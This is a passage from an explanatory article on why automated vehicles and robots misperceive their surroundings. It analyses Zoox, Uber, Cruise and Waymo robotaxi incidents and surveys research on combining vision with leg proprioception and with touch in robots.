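All these gains, like those of the retrained robot arms, came without a new sensor. The study did not test glare, fog or dust, and it had no radar to compare with the cameras. It included night, rain and snow, but NHTSA largely leaves darkness and ordinary rain out of its investigation, reasoning that headlights and wipers may be enough to deal with them.

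## Robotaxis with many sensors that still misread the scene

Robotaxis have no driver to correct them, and most carry radar and lidar as well as cameras. They still misread roads, which suggests that the camera is not the main weak point of automated driving. Accident and recall reports often contain enough detail to work out why these errors happen.

Such failures can arise at four points. The sensors may not register something (sensing). The software may mislabel an object (classification) or predict its movement incorrectly (prediction). Even when these steps succeed, the software may fail to identify what the situation requires (interpretation).

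### A fire scene hidden by smoke

Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds its own small driverless vehicles instead of converting ordinary cars. Its brochure lists cameras, radars and lidars (Zoox, 2025), and Scale AI's *How Zoox Builds Autonomous Vehicles From the Wheels Up* also lists long-wave infrared sensors, which detect heat. According to The Robot Report, a sensor pod at each corner of the vehicle has a 270-degree field of view, so both front pods cover the road ahead.

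On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox robotaxi came to a fire where emergency crews were working. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and nobody had put cones around it. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) says the vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator then guided it as it reversed, and the crews placed cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox found no injuries and no record of a similar event.

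Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its public robotaxis because it "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". The company first tightened its measures to keep vehicles away from fires, then released new software to the whole fleet on 15 July. It added no sensor, so it evidently believes the existing ones can detect heavy smoke.

In the recall report, Zoox says the update improves an existing ability to detect and respond to heavy smoke. But in a statement quoted in TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*, the company says it improves the detection of emergency scenes by "adding the ability to detect and respond to heavy smoke". If the statement is more accurate, the vehicle that drove into the fire scene had no way to recognise smoke. The recall report doesn't make clear which is right, because Zoox left the cause field blank and named no sensor.

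### What smoke does to each sensor

Most smoke particles are less than a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across. That is close to the wavelength of visible light, so smoke scatters it strongly. Car lidars typically use laser light with a wavelength of about 0.9 or 1.5 micrometres, which smoke also scatters, and their pulses have to cross the smoke twice. If the smoke removes light at a rate of σ per metre, the share that survives a distance L is

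e^(−σL) for a camera and e^(−2σL) for a lidar.

With σ = 0.1 for both, about 5% of the light from an object 30 metres away reaches the camera directly, but only 0.25% of a lidar pulse completes the round trip. The smoke also reflects some of the pulse, so the lidar may register a vague object where there is only smoke.

Long-wave infrared (wavelengths of roughly 8 to 14 micrometres) passes through most smoke much more easily than visible light does, which is why firefighters carry thermal cameras. Its advantage is smaller in fog, whose droplets are about as large as the wavelength. Flames and hot gas also glow brightly in a thermal image and can hide cooler objects, such as a person. Radar passes through both smoke and fog.

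Heavy smoke can blind cameras and lidars at the same time, much as glare can blind two cameras that face the sun. The Zoox vehicle's radar and infrared sensors may still have had a usable signal.

Even a perfect signal would not have shown that the vehicle should stay out. If the radar had correctly shown a clear lane through the smoke, software that treated smoke only as a visibility problem could have driven in with more confidence. A person who sees heavy smoke across a city street expects firefighters on foot and hoses on the ground, and keeps away even if the lane looks clear. The software needs to associate smoke with those hazards without doing the same for steam from a manhole, or the vehicle will keep stopping unnecessarily.

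### The regulator's letter

On 8 July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of robotaxis interfering with police and other emergency workers (NHTSA, 2026). Some drove into active emergency scenes, some blocked ambulances and firefighters, and some failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison said emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases" and called the problem a functional insufficiency, which is safety engineers' term for a design that cannot cope with a situation even though nothing in the system has broken.

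The letter doesn't name a company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) interprets it as aimed at Waymo, which had driverless operations in 11 US cities. One of the incidents in the news at the time occurred in Dallas in late May. *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (Shepardson, 2026) cites local reports that a Waymo car partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building.

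Morrison's list combines different faults. Missing a flare may be a sensing problem, but a car that blocks an ambulance may have detected it and had no good plan for getting out of its way. The letter also gives no counts or mileage, so it doesn't show whether robotaxis obstruct emergency crews more often than human drivers do.

NHTSA is also developing national competency standards for automated cars. US law requires such standards to be objective, as NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* notes. It would be fairly easy to write an objective test of whether a car detects smoke at 50 metres, but much harder to write one of whether it understands a fire scene, because fire scenes differ so much.

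### A pedestrian with changing labels

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's software had recorded.

The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and the lidar 5.2 seconds before. In the video from the car's forward camera, she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. People at the site could probably have seen her sooner, since NTSB investigators found the road considerably brighter at night than a dashboard video suggested. Even so, the extra sensors worked as intended, detecting her while the car still had time to stop.

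The software then failed to settle on what she was.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
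| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It needed at least two positions to estimate a velocity, so it treated the newly labelled object as stationary or predicted that it would move as objects of its type usually do. For instance, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually travels along it. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, so the discarded positions would have shown steady movement towards the car's lane.

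The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, and it assigned no goal to pedestrians there. But if it had labelled her correctly and consistently, it might have predicted her path from her movement. Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its label changes.

The lost history mattered because the car still had room to stop when the software first labelled the woman a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and it limited how quickly the braking built up. At the car's speed, stopping within those limits would have taken about 42 metres, and the woman was about 50 metres away. When the software finally predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car needed about 40 metres to stop and had about 22.

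The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software slowed the car only gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour just before it hit her.

Uber relied on a human operator to step in, but the operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

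The Volvo had its own emergency braking, based on a camera and radar, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to the two companies, the radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to choose between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on. The car avoided the woman in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles per hour before impact in the other three. These results are optimistic because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the woman walked in a straight line at constant speed. They still suggest that a car with fewer sensors could have done better than one whose software kept discarding its measurements.

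### A person under the car

On 2 October 2023, also at night, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise (2024) published two investigations into the incident, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

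Exponent found no fault in the sensors or computers. Before the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise car had correctly detected, labelled and tracked both. It had also predicted a path for each and checked whether either path would cross its own. The failure was in prediction. The software treated each road user separately and did not check whether the two might hit each other, although their predicted paths were consistent with a collision.

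A better prediction might not have prevented the second impact. Exponent calculated that to avoid the pedestrian completely, the Cruise car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which was about when she landed in its lane. It started braking 0.25 seconds before contact and had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles per hour when it hit her. Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

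An attentive driver, however, would have avoided the dragging by noticing the impact and staying put. Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by where on the car the impact had occurred, which it inferred from the object's last tracked position. Just before the impact, the lidars used for this could detect little of the woman except a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side impact. It therefore tried to pull over to the edge of the road instead of making an emergency stop and staying there, as it would have done after a frontal impact.

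The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map led the software to conclude that it still had to move. It reached 7.7 miles per hour with the woman underneath.

Other sensors picked up information that could have corrected the mistake. A wide-angle camera on the left side captured her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software only briefly detected the legs and didn't label or track them. The car also had physical feedback. The anti-lock brakes activated 0.23 seconds after contact, when a front wheel ran over her, and the traction control activated at 3.8 seconds because her body resisted the car's motion.

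Another proprioceptive signal finally stopped the car. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the other three, and at 5.8 seconds the monitoring software treated the mismatch as a malfunction and ordered an immediate stop. This ended the dragging, even though the software had not inferred that a person was underneath. The car might have stopped sooner if the software had combined the wheel signals with the fact that the car had just hit someone. The designers would have to choose such a rule carefully, because kerbs and potholes can also disturb the wheels.

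The collision software got the pedestrian's location wrong. Correct labelling would not have helped after the impact, because the software handled every object other than a vehicle as it would a pedestrian. The intermittent labels in the last second therefore did not change its response.

Quinn Emanuel mainly examined what Cruise told regulators afterwards. Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning, but in their first meetings with officials they relied on a video to show it instead of mentioning it themselves. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video clearly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. The episode is a reason to be cautious about the Zoox and Waymo recall reports, which the companies wrote about themselves.

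### Closed lanes and construction zones

Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into closed sections of freeway. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 cars and describes 13 such events. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area passed between cones and entered lanes where work was under way.

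Waymo attributes the Phoenix cases to a failure to recognise the signs. In the Bay Area cases, it says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The sensors probably detected the cones, since the cars drove between them. But cones close a lane only because drivers know what the arrangement means, and software that can't interpret the arrangement would treat the gap between two cones as wide enough to drive through.

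A robotaxi's priorities can be wrong even if its software recognises the closure. Planning software often adds up penalties for each possible path and chooses the path with the lowest total. Suppose staying behind a swerving lorry carries a penalty of 8 and crossing a line of cones carries 5. The car will cross the cones, and more accurate sensors would not change that. Raising the cone penalty to 20 keeps the car out, but it may then fail to cross when a police officer waves it through.

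Waymo's June update changed the cars' recognition and priorities, and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its remote assistance and its advance information about planned closures. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June.

Waymo's new recall documents describe further incidents, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Eight closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without a collision or injury. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to use the shoulder to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. The software needed to understand why the police cars were driving slowly, as well as detect them accurately.

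California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company soon stopped freeway trips across the country. A recall covers 4,488 cars, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways.

In several other Waymo recalls, the car detected something but responded wrongly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that, on faster roads, may detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. The second November recall concerns cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

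### Where each system failed

The table sorts the failures by where they arose and gives a judgement on whether one more sensor would have helped. The Cruise accident has two rows because the car failed in different ways before and after the impact.

| Case | Main failure | Would another kind of sensor have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox, 2026 | Sensing, interpretation or both | Doubtful, since the vehicle already had radar and infrared |
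| Uber, 2018 | Classification, which then ruined the prediction | No, because two sensors had detected the pedestrian in time |
| Cruise, before the impact | Prediction | No, because the car was tracking both road users correctly |
| Cruise, after the impact | Sensing of the pedestrian's position | Probably, for example a contact sensor under the car |
| Waymo, 2026 | Interpretation, including priorities | Unlikely, if the sensors had detected the signs and cones |

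The Zoox entry is the least certain. If the company published the radar and infrared recordings from 20 June, they would show whether the vehicle detected any sign of the fire crews before it drove in.

### Do fleets with many sensors crash less often?

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers's report on the November recalls. This is the company's own estimate, but a difference that large would be hard to explain by chance. For example, if human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had 5, the expected number for the robotaxis could plausibly be from about 1.6 to 11.7, so the true reduction would be between about 88% and 98%.

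A fair comparison matters more than a large sample. Crash rates differ between city streets and freeways, between day and night, and between old and new cars, so the human crash rate has to come from similar cars driven in similar conditions. The result also depends on which crashes are counted. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, not counting the Tempe crash. The NTSB notes that another vehicle struck the test car in 33 of them.

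Even a fair comparison with human drivers would measure the whole service, not just the sensors. A robotaxi doesn't drink, get tired or look at a phone. It has detailed maps and remote staff, and the company can withdraw it from roads where it does badly, as Waymo has done with freeways. Any of these could lower the crash rate without any help from radar or lidar. Comparing Waymo's cars with Tesla's would not settle the camera-only dispute either, because the two companies also use different software, maps and roads.

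A fleet can also have a good overall record and still have a specific weakness. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. The San Francisco accident was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. Even with no such injuries in five million miles, the true rate could still be one every 1.7 million miles. Crash rates also leave out the 11 closed-lane incidents that Waymo reported for October and November, because they involved no collisions.

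A company could measure how much each kind of sensor helps by running the same software on recorded drives, removing one kind at a time, and comparing how early the software detects each hazard. It would need to retrain the software for each combination of sensors, because a network trained with lidar may do badly without it even when the other sensors provide enough information. Recordings are also a limited test of driving. If the software braked later without lidar, the car would end up in a different place, and the recording doesn't include what its sensors would have measured there.

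## A legged robot in snow and tall grass: correcting vision with feedback from the legs

A walking robot steps on the ground its sensors have just measured, so its legs can reveal errors in the measurement. Robotaxis rarely have such a check, although the Cruise car's wheel signals could have served as one.

*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that uses this check on ANYmal, a four-legged robot with three motors in each leg. The controller combines a terrain map with proprioception, and the robot can keep walking on proprioception alone when the map is wrong.

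### Why a height map misleads

ANYmal measures distances with lidars or depth cameras. Software combines the readings into a height map, a grid around the robot with one height per cell, and updates it 20 times a second. The controller then looks up 208 heights, 52 around each foot, at points 8 to 48 centimetres from that foot.

A single height per cell describes steps and slopes well, but it doesn't show whether the surface will hold a foot. Tall grass appears in the map as a raised surface, as a rock would. In deep snow, the map may show the top of the snow, while the foot sinks well below it. The map is ambiguous in both cases because the same heights fit firm and soft ground. A cell also can't record the height of both the ground and a branch above it, so low branches appear as tall obstacles.

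Other errors occur when the sensors work poorly. Stereo cameras calculate distance by matching details between two images. Snow has so few details to match that the robot's map stayed empty in one place. A reflective metal floor produced false distances that looked like a trench.

The map can be wrong even when every distance measurement is right, because the software places new readings according to the robot's estimated position. It calculates that position partly by assuming that a foot on the ground stays still, so when the feet slide, the estimate drifts and the map becomes inaccurate. Errors in the map and in the feedback from the legs are therefore not fully independent.

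A colour photograph can show that something is grass, so some of the ambiguity comes from the map rather than the scene. *Watch Your STEPP* (2025) used the ground's appearance to guide an ANYmal through tall grass and around trees. Appearance helps less with judging the depth of snow or spotting a loose rock that looks firm.

### Teacher and student

Miki and colleagues trained the controller in simulation, in two stages. The first produced a teacher policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts the policy to increase a score. The score rose when the robot moved at the commanded speed and fell when it slipped, knocked its shins or strained its motors. The teacher received the exact terrain heights and quantities a real robot can't measure directly, such as friction and the force on each foot.

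They then trained a student policy that received only proprioception and corrupted heights. As in DAgger, the student controlled the simulated robot and the teacher supplied the actions to imitate. Training reduced the sum

(student's action − teacher's action)² + 0.5 × (student's reconstruction − truth)².

The second term made the student reconstruct the true heights and the hidden facts from what it received.

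The program corrupted the heights by moving the measuring points sideways and adding random errors to the values. Some errors changed at every time step, and others lasted for a whole episode. The program used ordinary noise 60% of the time. Another 30% of the time it used large offsets, to imitate soft ground or a drifting position estimate. In the remaining 10% the errors were so large that the heights were useless. The program also gave different patches of terrain their own offsets, so the robot could walk from a patch with an accurate map into one where the map was wrong, as at the edge of deep snow.

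The simulator could prepare the student for snow and grass without modeling either. For the controller, much of the difficulty with snow is that the foot stops lower than the map indicates, and an offset reproduces that.

### The belief encoder and its gate

One set of heights can't reveal that the map is wrong, but several steps that land too low can. The student therefore contains a recurrent network, which passes a list of numbers from one time step to the next as a memory. At each step the network takes in proprioception, the map features l (96 numbers that summarise the heights) and its memory. It outputs an intermediate estimate b′. A small network g₁ then computes the gate,

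α = σ(g₁(b′)),

which consists of 96 numbers between 0 and 1. A second small network g₂ helps produce the belief state, the controller's running estimate of the terrain and the forces on the robot:

b = g₂(b′) + α ⊙ l.

Where α is near 1, the map features pass through to the belief state, and where it is near 0, the belief state depends on b′ alone. The gate works similarly to weighting by 1/variance, but instead of using specified variances, it learns whatever values help the student match the teacher. The map can still affect the belief state when α is near 0, because the recurrent network uses the map features to compute b′.

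The gate helped most when the map was good. On simulated stairs with small map errors, it reduced the difference between the student's and teacher's actions by 11%, from 0.961 to 0.854. With large errors, the reduction was under 4%, from 1.438 to 1.387. Much of the robustness to a bad map must therefore have come from the memory and from training on corrupted maps. Versions without a memory did worse, whether or not they had a gate.

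### One step onto foam

Miki and colleagues put a foam block in front of the robot. Its sensors measured the block as solid, although the foam could not support a foot. Suppose the map puts the top of the block at 20 centimetres, but the foam gives way until the foot is at 8 centimetres.

The controller sends target angles to the joints 50 times a second, and the leg swings down to land at a height of 20 centimetres. A solid block would stop the foot there and keep the joints from reaching their targets, but foam lets the foot keep going with little resistance. The joint angles show where the foot is, and the gap between the target and actual angles indicates how much load the leg is carrying. These readings fit a lower surface, so the belief state changes and the controller's next actions adjust the leg and body to that surface.

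The researchers decoded the terrain heights from the belief state to show how the robot's estimate changed. When the robot stepped on foam, the estimate started at the map's height, dropped soon after contact and stayed low once the foot had left the foam. The sensors did not accurately measure a clear acrylic block, so the robot walked as if the floor were flat until it hit the block. The estimate then rose and the robot changed its gait.

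They also covered the sensors completely and sent the robot up and down two stairs while the controller received random heights. The robot bumped into the first stair, then climbed. On the way down it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance. These demonstrations show how the correction works, but the researchers don't report success rates for them.

### What the map adds

For a measured comparison, Miki and colleagues used an earlier controller that had only proprioception. The robot tried each height of step ten times.

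| Test | With the height map | Proprioception only |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing a step | Reliable up to 30.5 cm | Success fell at 20 cm |
| Speed on flat ground | 1.2 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| Turning speed | 3 radians/s | 0.6 radians/s |
| Obstacle course | Finished without help | Got stuck on all three obstacles |

With the map, the robot lifted its legs higher before reaching the step and leaned forward so its hind legs could follow. Without the map, its front legs often caught on the edge.

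The speeds on flat ground, where there is nothing to step over, suggest that the map isn't the whole explanation. A controller without a map may have to step cautiously even there, in case it meets an obstacle. But the two controllers also differed in their training and in the commands they received. Measuring the new controller's speed with its sensors covered would have distinguished between these explanations.

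Outdoors, ANYmal hiked a 2.2-kilometre loop on the Etzel, a mountain in Switzerland, with 120 metres of climbing and slopes of up to 38%. It reached the summit in 31 minutes, compared with 35 on the official hiking sign. The whole loop took 78 minutes, against a hiking planner's estimate of 76. The robot did not fall, and it stopped only to have its batteries changed and a detached shoe put back on.

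Four ANYmals also used the controller in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition held in tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces with dust, fog and smoke. They covered more than 1,700 metres without a fall, and their team won. If falls happen independently at a constant rate, that record is still compatible with a rate of about one fall every 570 metres.

### Faults the training did not cover

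Miki and colleagues warn that the robot might step off a cliff. Its sensors can't measure the ground hidden behind the edge, and the policy moves the robot as if the surface continued. Training with random errors in the heights doesn't prepare the policy well for this, because heights missing behind an edge are a reason for caution. The robot can detect the mistake through proprioception only once its foot is over the edge.

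Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, measured how well a gate copes with unfamiliar faults. Their robot, a four-legged Unitree Go2 with one depth camera, has a gate that either passes the visual features or replaces them with zeros. Part of the gate's input is an estimate of how far off the features may be. The network learns this estimate, a variance v for each feature, by minimising

(error)²/v + log v,

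which is smallest when v equals the squared error. The network therefore does best by stating a large variance for images on which it tends to be wrong.

In simulation, the gate rejected 96.9% of readings with kinds of corruption used in training, such as a blocked image. It rejected 76.0% of those corrupted by stripes and mirror-like patches, which were not used in training. Its underlying score still separated good images from bad ones almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.995), so a stricter threshold would have rejected more of the corrupted readings. But a designer would have to choose that threshold without examples of the fault.

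Wang and colleagues ran 180 trials on the real robot with six kinds of corruption. The robot stood still in a third of the trials. All seven failures happened while it was moving on stairs, and five of them involved motion blur, which the gate had not been trained on.

Zhang, Klemm and colleagues, who work in the same laboratory as Miki, write in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) that heavy noise in training makes controllers robust but conservative. Such controllers tend to struggle where the robot must be very agile or place its feet precisely. The team instead gives every cell of the map a variance as well as a height, so the controller can treat a hidden spot differently from one the robot has measured well.

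They also avoid the ordinary fusion formula, which would become overconfident if the robot kept guessing the height of the same hidden spot. Under their rule, repeating an equally uncertain guess leaves the variance unchanged. When a new estimate is better, the rule treats its variance as no less than half the old one. It then replaces the old height with probability

old variance/(old variance + new variance).

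If the old variance is 4 and the new variance is 1, the rule raises the new variance to 2, and the replacement happens two-thirds of the time.

### Switching off the camera or cleaning up the image

Several newer controllers decide explicitly when to stop using vision. For *RENet*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compress and rebuild depth images from simulation. The network rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so when the error exceeds a threshold, the robot switches to proprioception. Their small four-legged robot used vision in sparse grass and switched in dense grass. It also walked a kilometre outdoors, over grass, stairs and platforms, in about 25 minutes without intervention. Strong outdoor light remains a weakness.

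*VB-Com* (Ren, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses recent proprioception, the robot's sensing of its own body, to choose between a policy with vision and one without. Two networks use this data to predict how well each policy would do from that moment. If the prediction for the vision policy falls too low, the robot switches to the one without vision.

The two checks suit different faults. An image check can respond to a degraded image before the robot touches anything, but it may miss foam, because a depth image of foam can look normal. A body check can detect that the ground is not where the image shows it, but only after the ground has disturbed the robot. Humanoids fall more easily than four-legged robots, and Ren and colleagues point out that earlier work on combining the senses mostly used four-legged robots in situations where a late reaction seldom causes a fall.

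*CAP* (2026) describes a humanoid controller that doesn't switch. It trains a network to reconstruct a clean depth image from a damaged one, and it uses the result together with proprioception at all times. On a real Unitree G1 robot, five attempts per condition gave these successes:

| Camera | Stairs | Platform | Gap | Mixed course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Partly covered | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
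| Fully covered | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the camera fully covered, the robot failed all 15 attempts on the three courses other than stairs, far too many failures to be chance. The legs give feedback only after contact. A foot that hits a stair can lift higher on the next try, but a foot over a gap touches nothing, and by then the robot's weight may already be moving forward.

An image from a partly covered camera is still worth using. In simulations with heavy but incomplete image corruption, CAP succeeded in at least 97% of attempts on platforms, gaps and hurdles, while a controller that switched to proprioception failed every time under the same conditions. The comparison somewhat favours CAP, because the switching controller had trained with only ordinary sensor noise.

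A robot also has to practise walking without vision before it can fall back on proprioception. When Wang and colleagues left this practice out of the teacher's training, the resulting student failed every simulated test with strong corruption, even on rough level ground. A version with the practice but no gate succeeded in 73% to 96% of attempts, depending on the terrain, and the full system succeeded in 95% to 100%. As with ANYmal, training contributed more to robustness than the gate did.

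Proprioception alone also works poorly over a long walk. *Proprioceptive Simultaneous Base and Terrain Elevation Estimation for Legged Robot Locomotion* (2026) builds a height map from foot contacts alone, but explains that slips and small sensor errors add up until the robot's estimated position drifts from its true one.

Distance sensors in the feet can provide the information slightly earlier. *Learning Locomotion on Discrete Terrain via Minimal Proximity Sensing* (2026) compared them with a height map. When the error in the robot's estimate of its own movement was increased from zero to four times the usual training level, success fell by 24.3% with the foot sensors and by 51.7% with the map.

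The robot in *PointWalker* (2026) still uses lidar, but it works directly from the measured points instead of a height map. This lets it climb stairs with see-through treads, which a height map can't represent correctly. Carrying 25 kilograms, it covered a 2.5-kilometre mountain route with 200 metres of climbing in about 46 minutes. That is nearly twice ANYmal's average speed on the Etzel, but the routes and robots were different.

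### Touching things to find out

ANYmal discovers soft ground by accident as it walks. A robot can also touch something on purpose to learn about it, which researchers call interactive perception. Lifting the milk carton was an example. A robot might also push a box to see whether it moves, or shake a tin to find out whether it is empty. In *Zero-shot Interactive Perception* (2026), a robot arm is asked questions such as what is written under an eraser, and it picks up the eraser to find out.

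In *Load-bearing Assessment for Safe Locomotion of Quadruped Robots on Collapsing Terrain*, Medeiros, Dessy and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on a one-metre platform of wooden planks that tilt when a foot presses on the wrong part. The height map showed a flat, solid surface, so their four-legged robot tested each spot by pressing on it before putting its weight there.

The software first plans a full stride and calculates the largest and smallest forces that the next foothold will have to bear in each direction. The robot shifts its weight over the other three legs and applies each of these forces for a tenth of a second. It has no force sensors in its feet, so it estimates the force f from the joints:

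f = −(Jᵀ)⁻¹(τ − h).

Here τ is the torque measured at the joints, h is the torque needed to hold and move the leg itself, and J describes the leg's geometry. (Robot arms can detect contact from their motor currents in a similar way.) If the foot moves more than 3 centimetres during the test, the software treats the spot as collapsing, and the robot tries another. If the spot holds, the robot tests four points around it.

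The robot crossed the platform in all five reported trials, taking an average of 6.5 minutes, or about 15 centimetres a minute. With the same kind of controller but without the pressing test, the robot got its legs trapped under the planks. The test isn't fully reliable, because the robot may have to press slightly less hard than planned to keep its balance on three legs.

At that speed, a robot should test the ground only where the risk of a collapse justifies the delay. If a test takes c seconds, a fall wastes F seconds and the chance of a collapse is p, a reliable test saves time on average when p × F is greater than c. With a 30-second test and an hour lost to a fall, the chance of a collapse has to exceed about 0.8%. A camera could help by picking out the places where a collapse is likely, and Medeiros and colleagues suggest using one to avoid unnecessary tests.

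Testing an object by touch may also change what the robot is trying to measure. *I Won't Know Until I Try* (2026) notes that a push can show whether an object is movable but also shifts it, and that lifting a bottle to see whether it is empty changes the robot's grip. The robot then has to update its plan for both the new information and the new position. The review *Active Visual Perception* (2025) adds that contact can damage an object or make a change that the robot can't undo. It recommends interactive perception mainly when moving the camera can't safely provide the answer. A robot doesn't need to touch a bottle to read the label on the back, for example, because it can move its wrist camera.

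## Touch when the hand hides the object

A gripper's fingers often hide what they are holding, and camera images don't directly show how hard the fingers are pressing. People's fingers also hide objects, but people can feel what they are holding. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, cite experiments on people with anaesthetised fingertips who could still see their hands. They picked up some objects, but they squeezed too hard and dropped others, so sight was a poor substitute for touch, at least in people who had always had both.

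### Learning to insert a peg

*Making Sense of Vision and Touch* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) was an early demonstration that a robot could learn to combine the two senses. A robot arm had to push a peg into a hole in a box, with about 2 millimetres of clearance. It had a colour and depth camera, joint sensors, and a force sensor between the arm and the peg, so it felt contact through the peg. The vertical force changed when the peg touched the box, peaked when the peg caught on the edge of the hole, and fell when it slid in.

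Each sense had its own encoder, which output 128 means and 128 variances. The network then multiplied the resulting bell curves together. This gives the same weighting by 1/variance that Ernst and Banks tested in people, except that the network learned the variances. It was trained on predictions that needed no human labelling, such as whether the next movement would cause contact and whether an image and a force reading came from the same moment. A second network learned by trial and error to insert the peg.

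In simulation, the complete system pushed the peg all the way in 78% of the time. Removing the colour images, the depth images or the force readings lowered the success rate, and removing depth lowered it the most. Without training to match images to force readings, the success rate fell to 22%, even though the robot still had all its sensors. Much of the benefit therefore came from training that linked the senses.

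On a real robot arm, a policy trained with a triangular peg also inserted square and hexagonal ones more than 70% of the time. The robot recovered when the researchers occasionally covered its camera, but they showed this in a video without giving a success rate.

### Touch with and without a wrist camera

*Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (Yang, Tangri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether touch could replace the close-up view from a wrist camera. The team, at the Toyota Research Institute, put two FlexiTac pads on the insides of a gripper's fingers. The pads are thin sheets whose electrical resistance drops where they are pressed. Each one records a 32-by-16 map of pressure about 99 times a second. It measures how hard an object presses into the finger, but not the sideways pull (shear) of an object that is about to slip.

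The policy was ACT, which takes images, so Yang and colleagues turned each pressure map into one. They treated the 512 pressures as a greyscale picture, copied it into the red, green and blue channels and enlarged it to 224 by 224 pixels. The ResNet-18 that processed the camera images also processed the two maps. It had learned its filters from ImageNet photographs, but some were probably useful because pressure maps also contain edges and blobs. At every step, the policy predicted the next 19 positions of the arm's joints and averaged them with its earlier predictions for the same moments.

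The study covers six families of tasks, with about 200 successful demonstrations for each and 1,000 rollouts in total. On three of the tasks, Yang and colleagues trained four policies from the same demonstrations: one with both touch and wrist-camera images, one with touch but not the wrist images, one with the wrist images but not touch, and one with neither. All four also had a camera overlooking the scene and one at the robot's own position. The table gives the success rates over 60 attempts each.

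| Task | Neither touch nor wrist camera | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 21.7% | 50.0% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Inserting a plug | 15.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 21.7% | 46.7% | 71.7% | 65.0% |

Touch added 60 percentage points for the bag, 32 for the plug and 50 for the whiteboard without a wrist camera, but 22, 17 and 18 with one. Touch sensors and wrist cameras seem to provide much of the same information, although they work on different physical principles.

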